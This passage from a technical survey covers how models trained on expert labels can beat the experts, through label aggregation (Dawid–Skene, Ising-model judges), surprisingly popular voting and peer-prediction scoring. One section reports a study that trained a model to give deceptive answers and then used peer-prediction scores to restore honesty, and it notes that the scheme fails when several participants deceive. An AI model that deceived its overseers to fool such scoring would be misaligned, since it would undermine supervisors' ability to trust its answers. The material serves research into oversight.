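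To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model had played against the weakest Stockfish setting and compared its moves with moves sampled at higher temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and in some positions the chance rose by more than five percentage points. The model also chose the move Stockfish ranked best more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably but blunder in different ways, so a vote removes the blunders.

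The failure of the 1500 model needs an explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. They measured the variety of moves in common positions by normalised entropy:

$$\frac{-\sum_y f(y|x)\log_2 f(y|x)}{\log_2|\mathcal Y|}$$

where $f(y|x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ in position $x$, and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of legal moves. The value is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. It was highest in the games of players up to 1000, lower for those up to 1300 and lowest for those up to 1500, as the explanation predicts.

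But three data sets are limited evidence. The measure also counts variety among good moves, and it leaves out most of the middle game, where positions are too rare. Both successful models stopped at about 1500, so that may be the limit for a network of this size playing without seeing the board.

A simulation isolates the role of diversity better. Five artificial experts each used a distorted copy of the correct rule to sort random data into ten classes. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the copies differed a lot and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as denoising and say it provides no evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions that a human expert could not have found.

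### Many specialists

Abreu and colleagues call this first way of surpassing a panel "skill denoising", which applies when all experts label the same kinds of case and make independent errors. They also describe "skill selection", in which each expert mostly labels cases they understand, and "skill generalization", in which the model combines what different experts know to answer questions unlike any it saw in training.

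Abreu and colleagues tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world, and where an expert lacked a fact, the program substituted a false one. For the denoising test, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature one, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

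Experts who are usually wrong can produce a model that is usually right if their mistakes differ. On any given question, about 20 of the 100 experts choose the true answer, while the other 80 are spread over many false ones, so the true answer gets the most votes. If there were only two possible answers, the 80 would all choose the same false one and outvote the 20. A pathology panel that chooses between ADH and DCIS is much closer to this two-answer case, so the 80% figure has little bearing on it.

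Skill selection matters most when people outside a field share popular misconceptions about it. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that five specialists each cover a fifth of the cases. Each is always right in their own field, but misconceptions leave them right only 30% of the time elsewhere. If all five label every case, the right answer gets $0.2+0.8\times0.3=44\%$ of the votes, and a model at temperature zero is always wrong. If the specialist instead provides more than two sevenths (about 29%) of the labels in their own field, the right answer gets a majority and the same model is always right.

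Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues gives a condition that any such gain must meet when there are two experts, $a$ and $b$, and the model samples at temperature one. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be expert $a$'s expected reward on case $x$, and $g(a|x)$ the probability that a label on that case comes from $a$. To beat both experts, the model must satisfy

$$E_x\big[g(b|x)\,(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))\big]>0 \quad\text{and}\quad E_x\big[g(a|x)\,(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\big]>0$$

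Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem:

$$E_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

Each expert must, on balance, provide more of the labels where they are the better judge, but this condition is not sufficient. If $a$ is right about everything and labels more of the cases that $b$ gets wrong, the condition holds, but no model can beat $a$.

An ordinary panel fails this condition because every expert judges every case, so $g(a|x)-g(b|x)$ is always zero. A hospital could meet it by sending each case to the appropriate specialist. Cunningham describes a tumour-recognition model whose training scans of children come from a pediatric radiologist and whose scans of animals come from a veterinary one. He also warns that the effect can reverse where the most talkative people know least, as with conspiracy theories.

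In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in some of 5,000 small fields. Experts' tendency to write only about fields they knew varied from strong to complete. At the weakest setting, an expert who had mastered a field wrote about every fact in it, but only a fifth of the facts in a field they knew nothing about. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as experts kept more strictly to what they knew.

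Abreu and colleagues present this as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but by their description, the program still generated each expert's false beliefs separately, so the mistakes were about as scattered as in the denoising test. The experiment confirms that the model benefits when experts write about what they know, but it does not show that this would overcome an error most of the other experts share.

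### Questions that no expert can answer

For skill generalization, the test questions required two facts from different experts. For example, a question might ask which award a film's screenwriter received, when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows about the award. Abreu and colleagues used a larger language model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and included 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, so that the model could learn the format. After training, the model could recall almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the cross-expert questions correctly. Shortcuts such as giving the most common answer for the second relation got 20%.

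Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised accuracy to 37%. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model first wrote down the connecting entity (here, the screenwriter). Abreu and colleagues regard this as skill selection because some expert could have answered the question at each step.

They argue that a network that favours simple solutions will learn to chain facts once memorising every two-step answer would take more entries than storing the single facts plus a fixed overhead for chaining. With 80,000 two-step answers and 54,500 facts, chaining was probably already the simpler solution. The model still failed on most questions, so the argument does not seem to describe actual training closely.

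Cunningham calls the same idea interpolation and shows it with a small linear model. Suppose a meal costs 8 with wine and dessert, 4 with only dessert and 6 with only wine. One person knows the first two prices and another knows the first and third. Neither can work out the price of the meal on its own, but a computer that has all three prices can, because $4+6-8=2$. This assumes that each extra costs the same with or without the other.

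Interpolation is one of five ways in which he thinks an imitator could beat people, and three of them match the taxonomy.

| Cunningham's mechanism | Term in Abreu and colleagues | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Skill denoising | Scattered mistakes cancel |
| Specialization | Skill selection | People mostly write about what they know |
| Interpolation | Skill generalization | Different people's knowledge combines into a new answer |
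| Priors | – | The computer's starting assumptions fit the world better |
| Tacit knowledge | – | The computer learns judgments that people make well but cannot explain |

Tacit knowledge helps because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. However, the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters rewarded.

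A model with better priors might even correct a misconception that the whole panel shares. If an astronomer's records contained a cycle that nobody had noticed, a computer that fitted cycles well could learn from those records alone to predict new observations better than the astronomer. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model beating people in this way. Experiments in which weak models supervise stronger ones come closer to testing this possibility, because the stronger model starts with knowledge its supervisor lacks.

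## Weighting experts by estimated competence

Majority labels and vote shares count every expert equally, which wastes the knowledge of the best members when some experts are much more accurate than others. On the earlier panel of one expert at 95% and four at 55%, following the best expert alone would be much more accurate than a majority vote, but that expert is hard to identify without the right answers.

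Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the experts' error rates and the right answers together, using only the verdicts. The program gives more weight to experts who usually give the probable answer. It then uses the new weights to re-estimate which answers are probable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

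### The model and its two alternating steps

The model assumes that each case $i$ has one true answer $y_i$, which nobody sees. A share $p_k$ of all cases has the true answer $k$. Each expert $j$ has an error table, whose entry $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that the expert answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. This table contains more information than a single accuracy figure. For example, a pathologist might recognise 95% of DCIS slides but call 30% of ADH slides DCIS. A DCIS verdict from this pathologist is then only about three times as likely on a DCIS slide as on an ADH slide, while an ADH verdict is 14 times as likely on an ADH slide as on a DCIS slide.

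The central assumption is conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true answer, one expert's verdict carries no information about another's. The probability of a set of verdicts $v_{i1},\dots,v_{iR}$ from $R$ experts is then a product:

$$P(v_{i1},\dots,v_{iR}\mid y_i=k)=\prod_{j=1}^{R}\theta^{(j)}_{k,v_{ij}}$$

The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm starts from a guess at the answers, such as the vote shares, counts each expert's errors against it, and then alternates two steps. In the expectation step, it uses the current error tables to compute the probability $\mu_{ik}$ that $k$ is the true answer to case $i$:

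$$\mu_{ik}=\frac{p_k\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{k,v_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'}p_{k'}\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{k',v_{ij}}}$$

In the maximisation step, it treats these probabilities as fractional answers and counts each expert's errors again. With $N$ cases, and with $\mathbf 1[v_{ij}=l]$ equal to 1 if expert $j$ answered $l$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\theta^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_i\mu_{ik}\,\mathbf 1[v_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i\mu_{ik}},\qquad p_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mu_{ik}$$

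Each round either raises the probability of the observed verdicts under the model or leaves it unchanged. The algorithm can still stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so running it from several starting guesses is sensible.

Suppose that two experts with an accuracy of 0.9 say A and three with an accuracy of 0.6 say B, and that both answers are equally common. The odds in favour of A are

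$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=\Big(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\Big)^3=\frac{81}{3.375}=24$$

so A is right with probability 96%, although the majority chose B. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which an expert with accuracy $a$ has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. That is 2.20 for each strong expert and 0.41 for each weak one, and it would take eleven weak experts to outvote the two strong ones. Over many cases, this panel's weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time and its majority vote 87.7%, which is worse than one strong expert alone.

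The program has to estimate the accuracies that these weights require. If it starts from majority labels, the strong experts match the label on 86% of cases and the weak ones on 68%. These first estimates understate the gap but already yield odds of 3.6 to 1 in favor of A. With many cases, further rounds bring the estimates close to 90% and 60%.

### What votes alone can identify

It may seem strange that anyone can measure accuracy without a single known answer. The information comes from how often the experts agree. Suppose there are two possible answers and expert $j$ is right with probability $a_j$ whichever is true. Two experts who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is

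$$d_{jk}=(2a_j-1)(2a_k-1)$$

With three experts there are three such equations, and solving them for the first expert gives

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{d_{12}\,d_{13}}{d_{23}}$$

If three experts have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the first two agree on 82% of cases and each agrees with the third on 58%. Subtracting the disagreement rate from the agreement rate for each pair gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16, so $(2a_1-1)^2 = 0.64 \times 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64$ and the first expert's accuracy $a_1$ is either 0.9 or 0.1. The votes cannot rule out 0.1, because experts with accuracies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 would agree equally often, so one has to assume that the experts are usually right.

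Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count the unknowns for the full model with two answers. Each of $R$ experts has two error rates, and the share of positive cases adds one more unknown, for a total of $2R+1$. The possible vote patterns provide $2^R-1$ independent frequencies. With two experts, there are five unknowns but only three frequencies, so the votes alone are not enough to estimate all the unknowns. With three experts, there are seven of each, which is just enough to estimate the error rates but not to test the independence assumption as well. With four or more, a test is possible, though Walter and Irwig warn that it may have little power.

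In one example, three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model estimates that 5.4% of the men had it.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Probability of thickening if only this reader reports it | 27% | 6% | 27% |

The last row follows from the estimates. A majority vote would classify all of these men as healthy, so the model is useful for deciding whom to re-examine. But the shares of missed cases have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few men had the condition. Walter and Irwig also note that reader 2 may not be less accurate, since the same votes would result if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes.

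Adding possible answers makes the estimates less stable. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which requires estimating 60 error rates. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) finds that using a full table of error rates for every annotator can overfit to chance patterns, and proposes hybrids with simpler tables.

### When the weaker experts copy one another

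If the three weak experts in the example always give the same answer, and that answer is still right 60% of the time, they form a majority on every case. A program that starts from majority labels will then treat them as always right. Each strong expert agrees with them on only 58% of cases, and so appears barely better than chance.

| | True accuracy | First estimate, independent errors | Final estimate, independent errors | First estimate, weak experts copy | Final estimate, weak experts copy |
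|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each strong expert | 90% | 86% | 90% | 58% | 58% |
| Each weak expert | 60% | 68% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The program then follows the copyists on every case and is right 60% of the time. Starting from vote shares leads to the same result after a few rounds. Trying more starting guesses may not help, because the false estimates fit the votes better than the true accuracies do, making each case's votes about three times as probable on average. They fit better because the program assumes that experts err independently, and three such experts could agree on every case only if they were always right or always wrong.

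Perfect copying is easy to notice because the strong experts agree on 82% of cases, while the false estimates predict 51%. Merging the copyists into one expert restores the estimates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Partial dependence is harder to detect. Torrance (1994) finds that it generally makes the dependent observers' error rates look too low and the independent observers' rates too high. Walter and Irwig expect dependence among clinicians with similar training, who are likely to misjudge the same patients. Weighting experts by agreement may therefore give too much weight to those who share a school of thought and too little to those who trained elsewhere.

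Even with the correct accuracies, multiplying the experts' odds would overcount the copyists. In the original split, their three votes should count as only one, so the true odds for A are 81 to 1.5, or 54 to 1, whereas multiplying all the votes gives 24 to 1. Both favor A, but with twenty copyists voting for B, multiplying would give odds of 41 to 1 for B, while the true odds would still be 54 to 1 for A.

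### Harder cases, joint training and dependence

Dawid and Skene's error tables are the same for every case, although some cases are obviously harder than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add a difficulty for each case. Labeller $i$ with skill $\alpha_i$ is right on case $j$ with probability

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $1/\beta_j$ is the difficulty. On a very hard case everybody is reduced to guessing, and on a very easy one anybody with positive skill is right. A negative skill means that someone usually gives the wrong answer, and the program then counts their vote in reverse.

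In a simulation, fifty labellers judged 1,000 images. All were perfect on the easy half, while on the hard half a few good labellers were right 95% of the time and the rest 54%. The new model got 4.5% of the labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. (The paper says that good labellers outnumbered bad ones 25 to 1, but a majority of such people would almost never be wrong, so the ratio must be the other way round.)

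Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, estimate the expert weights and train the classifier at the same time. Let $\alpha_j$ be the share of positive cases that expert $j$ calls positive, $\beta_j$ the share of negative cases that the expert calls negative, and $v_{ij}$ the verdict, coded 1 or 0. If $\mu_i$ is the probability that case $i$ is positive, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i}=w^\top x_i+c+\sum_j v_{ij}\Big[\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}+\ln\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}\Big]$$

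Here $x_i$ lists the case's measured features, $w^\top x_i$ is the classifier's contribution, which acts as an additional vote on the case, and $c$ is a constant. After each round, the program retrains the classifier on the new probabilities as soft labels. The method also accepts prior knowledge about an expert, such as seniority, which works like adding imaginary past verdicts to that expert's record.

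Neither extension removes the assumption of independent errors. Raykar and colleagues say in a footnote that it is "not true in general", since nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer. A more direct remedy is to model the dependence itself. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring particles influence one another. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes for answer 1 and 0 otherwise, the votes on a case with true answer $y$ have probability

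$$P(J\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

The parameter $h_j$ describes judge $j$'s own tendency, and $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote for answer 1 together. If the $W_{jk}$ do not depend on the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with corrected weights. Otherwise, the rule also needs a term for every pair of judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in some situations, even though every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors as judges are added, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero.

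The version with separate $W_{jk}$ for each true answer can have too many unknowns for a small panel. By the same count as before, it has 31 unknowns for five experts, which equals the number of frequencies their votes provide. For four experts, it has 21 unknowns but the votes provide only 15 frequencies, so the votes alone can't determine the model.

### How much weighting has improved real labels

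Raykar and colleagues tested joint training on four real radiologists' ratings of 75 breast lesions on MRI scans. Biopsies had shown which lesions were malignant. The table gives the AUC with this panel and with two panels that the researchers simulated on mammograms. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Panel | Classifier, majority vote | Classifier, joint training | Estimated labels, majority vote | Estimated labels, joint training |
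|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 simulated experts, 3 novices | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| 1 simulated expert, 7 novices | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.872 | 0.967 |
| 4 real radiologists | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.937 | 0.944 |

For the MRI scans, a classifier trained on the biopsy results reached 0.909, so joint training closed more than half the gap. But with 75 lesions, each of these figures has a standard error of nearly 0.05, about the size of the improvement. The estimated labels themselves hardly improved with the real radiologists, but improved much more in the simulations, where skill was very uneven and errors were independent by design. On the radiologists' original five-point scale, the weighted labels matched the biopsy category on seven more lesions than majority vote did.

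Whitehill and colleagues had twenty crowd workers judge whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, then compared the workers' combined labels with those of two certified experts in reading facial expressions. Weighted labels matched the experts' labels on 78% of the photographs, while majority labels matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

Language models that judge other models' answers provide newer and larger tests. Balasubramanian and colleagues used six such judges on relevance, toxicity and summary quality, and report better results than methods that assume independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the judges' errors overlap. They convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

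$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models that were each given two styles of instruction. Their errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right on 92% of the same kind of comparison, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. More accurate experts can therefore still be poor checks on one another.

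However, a panel with more independent evidence isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined eleven strong and weak judges into a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models. They also trained a program that used 100 cases with known answers to choose between trusting all majority verdicts equally and applying one of several rules for discounting them. On all eight new collections of factual claims, it chose to trust the verdicts equally.

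### The invented panel and a few known answers

In the 1,000-case example, all five experts are equally good, so weighting them by competence gives the same answers as a majority vote and the same score of 692. No rule based only on the votes can do better, because the majority is more often right than wrong even in the 3–2 splits.

Weighting makes the labels overconfident. Any two of these experts agree on 64.2% of the cases. From that rate, the agreement formula gives an estimated accuracy of 77%, but each expert is right on only 68.9% of the answerable cases.

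| Split | Probability that the majority is right, from the model | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 77% | 64% |
| 4–1 | 97% | 79% |
| 5–0 | 99.7% | 87% |

A test of the independence assumption would probably not reveal the problem. Five independent experts with 77% accuracy would produce about 265 unanimous votes, 414 four-to-one splits and 320 three-to-two splits. The example has 270, 400 and 330. These differences are well within chance variation, even though the experts' errors correlate at 0.20, almost as strongly as those of the ten language models.

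The extensions do not help with the misconception either. In the model of Whitehill and colleagues, difficulty can lower a skilled expert's accuracy to 50%, but never to the 30% seen on the 200 misleading cases. Joint training could make the error worse, because the classifier would learn the misconception from the votes and then add its own vote for it.

Known answers add information that the votes lack. Whitehill and colleagues explain how to hold the true answer fixed in cases where it is known, so that the program counts errors against it. Known answers also make very small panels usable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to two language models, too few to rely on their votes alone, and uses 400 human labels to set the initial error tables.

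On the invented panel, the program could estimate the experts' average accuracy from 100 known answers, with a standard error of about three percentage points. That is enough to show that 77% is too high, so the program could lower its confidence. But the majority would still win every split, because all five experts would still have equal weight.

Correcting the misconception also requires recognising the cases it affects, perhaps by a visible feature they share. A random sample of 90 answerable cases would include about 20 of them, and the majority would be right on only about three. A program with a separate error table for these cases would then learn to count the experts' votes on them in reverse. That would raise the number of right answers among the 200 affected cases from 33 to 167, and the total from 692 to more than 820. If the aim is to train a model rather than to label these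 cases, the best weights also depend on which errors the model inherits, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows.

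## Asking experts for more than a vote

No rule that uses only the votes can beat 692 on the invented panel. But the experts may know things that their votes leave out, and a rule can use that knowledge only if someone asks them for it. A pathologist who has seen through a common misconception may also know that most colleagues still hold it. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may be certain that it is not a heart disease.

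### The surprisingly popular answer

Besides voting, each expert can predict how the others will vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. Those who say yes see little reason for anyone to disagree.

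In the model that Prelec and his co-authors use, 20 out of 21 people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two thirds vote yes given that it is not. Everybody knows both figures and starts from odds of 7 to 5 that it is the capital. After taking their own evidence into account, yes voters are 2/3 sure of their answer and no voters 5/6 sure of theirs. Each group predicts the share of yes votes by averaging over the two possibilities:

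$$\text{yes voters: }\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac67,\qquad \text{no voters: }\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac57$$

On average, respondents predict that 81% will vote yes, but only 67% do. "No" therefore gets 33% of the votes, more than the predicted 19%, so it is the rule's answer. The table compares this with a question about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina.

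| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability that it is the capital | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if it is the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if it is not | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters / no voters | 67% / 83% | 67% / 83% |
| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions draw identical votes and confidence but have different right answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, however many people take part.

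The theorem behind the rule covers questions with two possible answers and an unlimited number of respondents. The respondents must share the same starting beliefs, know how common each kind of evidence would be under either answer, and update by Bayes' rule. Once the true answer is fixed, each person's evidence must be independent of everyone else's. The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they find more probable and that at least some vote for the wrong one.

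Call the right answer $a$ and the other $b$, and let $v_a$ be a vote for $a$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(v_a|a)}{p(v_a|b)}=\frac{p(a|v_a)}{p(b|v_a)}\Big/\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

People who vote for $a$ have stronger evidence for it than people who vote for $b$, so the odds on $a$ given a vote for it are higher than the starting odds. The ratio is therefore above one, so $a$ gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Every prediction is a weighted average of these two vote shares. When $a$ is true, no prediction can exceed the actual share and some must fall below it, so on average people underestimate the vote for the right answer.

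With more than two answers, several can beat their predictions at once. Prelec and his co-authors then give answer $k$ the score

$$V(k)=v_k\sum_i\frac{p_{k\to i}}{p_{i\to k}}$$

where $v_k$ is its vote share and $p_{k\to i}$ is the share that people who vote for $k$ predict for $i$. On the Philadelphia question, yes scores 0.8 and no scores 2. This version also assumes that people who vote for an answer find it more probable than anyone else does. Predicting an exact percentage for every answer is tedious when there are many, so *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) asks people only for the answer or ranking they expect from others.

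### Capitals, artworks and skin lesions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, where it made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer on claims about state capitals, judged by students at MIT and Princeton, but only 14% fewer on general-knowledge questions, because average predictions there were mostly close to 50–50 and so the rule seldom overturned a majority.

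In the study closest to an expert panel, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years of experience each saw 60 of 80 photographs of skin lesions that other doctors had already biopsied. They called each lesion benign or malignant, stated their confidence, and estimated how other dermatologists would divide. Measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the surprisingly popular answers agreed better with the biopsies than either the majority's answers or confidence-weighted votes did. But with 80 lesions, the size of the advantage is uncertain. In the paper's simulated studies, with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents, the rule's advantage was statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

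In each study, the average predictions determine the vote share an answer needs to win under the rule. If people who choose an answer predict an average share of $h$ for it and the others predict an average of $l$, the answer wins when its actual share $v$ exceeds the overall average prediction, $hv+l(1-v)$. This is equivalent to $v>l/(1-h+l)$.

| Answer | Predicted by those who chose it | Predicted by the others | Votes needed to win |
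|---|---|---|---|
| "True", state capitals | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| "True", general knowledge | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| "Malignant", dermatologists | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| "Above $30,000", art professionals | 53% | 14% | 23% |

These thresholds assume that the averages apply to every item, but the last one is close to the roughly 25% that Prelec and colleagues report. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, while the majority had a 10% chance. For the dermatologists, the rule would mostly turn narrow malignant majorities into benign verdicts. That can improve overall agreement with the biopsies, but kappa gives a missed cancer no more weight than an unnecessary biopsy.

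### What the rule does for the invented panel

Suppose that on the 200 misleading cases, experts with the misconception expect 90% of the panel to share their answer, while those who are right know about the misconception and expect 70% to hold it. The right answer is then more common than predicted whenever at least one of the five experts gives it, which happens 83% of the time. On the 700 cases with independent errors, experts who make a mistake don't notice it, so everyone expects 80% of the panel to agree with them, and the rule picks the majority answer. The score rises from 692 to about 826.

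The training target is one definite label per case, as with majority vote. A model trained on these labels would learn to give the right answer a probability of 94% on the 700 cases and 83% on the 200, so its most probable answer would be right on all 900. It would not need anyone's predictions for new cases.

The rule depends on dissenters knowing they are in the minority. If they are right by luck and expect as much agreement as everyone else does, the rule gives the majority answer again and the score falls back to 692. If nobody has the decisive evidence, the rule can at best find the answer that fits the available evidence, which may be wrong. Respondents can also cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be surprisingly popular, which in theory rewards honesty.

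Language models may not behave like the people in the theorem. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about panels of language models, the surprisingly popular rule does worse on average than a majority vote. A variant that uses what each model would have predicted if it had given a different answer does better than both.

### Judging experts by how well they predict each other

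Predictions can also be used to rank individual experts. In slides on their paper *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen describe a rule for comparing two experts, based on earlier work in game theory. Alice and Bob each answer a question and guess the other's answer. Alice counts as the stronger expert if her guess about Bob is right and his guess about her is wrong.

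In one example, a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. It turns four times, because its centre travels around a circle of radius 4, though the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows this can guess that Bob, who doesn't, will say three, but Bob has no reason to expect anyone to say four. The idea is that a person with more information can simulate a person with less, but not the other way round.

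This inference is sound if Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, and both reason in the same way from the same starting beliefs. But real experts often know different things. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) relaxes the assumption a little by allowing that more sophisticated people may be unable to predict some of the less sophisticated ones.

A person can also look like an expert on the subject just by knowing what other people think. When two people disagree on a question with two possible answers, the rule favours the one who expected the disagreement if the other did not. An assistant who has typed a pathologist's reports for twenty years might predict her diagnoses well without being able to read a slide, while she has no idea what he would guess. Similarly, a man who believes that the moon landings were faked knows that a stranger will disagree with him, but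 the stranger does not expect it, so the rule treats the man as the expert. Expecting the disagreement is good evidence of expertise only where people usually learn the common view first and the correction later.

The pairwise rule also assumes honesty. If a program rewarded people for predicting others and for being hard to predict, they could do well by answering at random. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore collect only answers and leave the predictions to a separate language model. Participant $s$ earns points when their answer $A_s$ helps this predictor $j$ anticipate the answer $A_t$ of another participant $t$:

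$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\big[\log P_j(A_t|A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\big]$$

If everyone has the same starting beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium rewards them more. If starting beliefs differ, this holds approximately for a large group drawn from one population. But the theorem is only about whether experts report what they believe, so an expert who sincerely holds a misconception loses nothing by reporting it.

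The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, and how well the scores tracked the truth depended on the field. Across fields and models, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A likely reason is that a popular wrong answer predicts other people's wrong guesses much better than an obscure fact does.

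The size of the predictor mattered too. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Grades given directly by a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method still requires some questions of that kind.

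In training, the scores determine which of two answers to the same question the model should prefer. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer, using a predictor with only 0.135 billion parameters, and the model regained most of the lost accuracy. The same training had little effect on models that had not learned to deceive. It restored the model's use of knowledge it already had, which falls short of teaching it something the panel did not know.

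The method can fail when enough participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller predictor usually still gave honest answers the higher score. The method can also fail when most of the panel shares a misconception, because the popular wrong answer is then the most useful one for predicting the others. If nobody knows the truth, the training pairs can only teach the model to prefer one uninformed answer to another.

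### Specialists who rule answers out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, ask experts for less than a full diagnosis. Each of the $K$ possible answers belongs to one specialist. For every case, a program picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer is theirs. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one answer.

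Such labels are enough to estimate how often a model is right. A model with accuracy $A$ never gives the ruled-out answer when it is right, and when it is wrong it does so with probability $1/(K-1)$. The share of cases on which it avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore

$$q=A+(1-A)\frac{K-2}{K-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=(K-1)q-(K-2)$$

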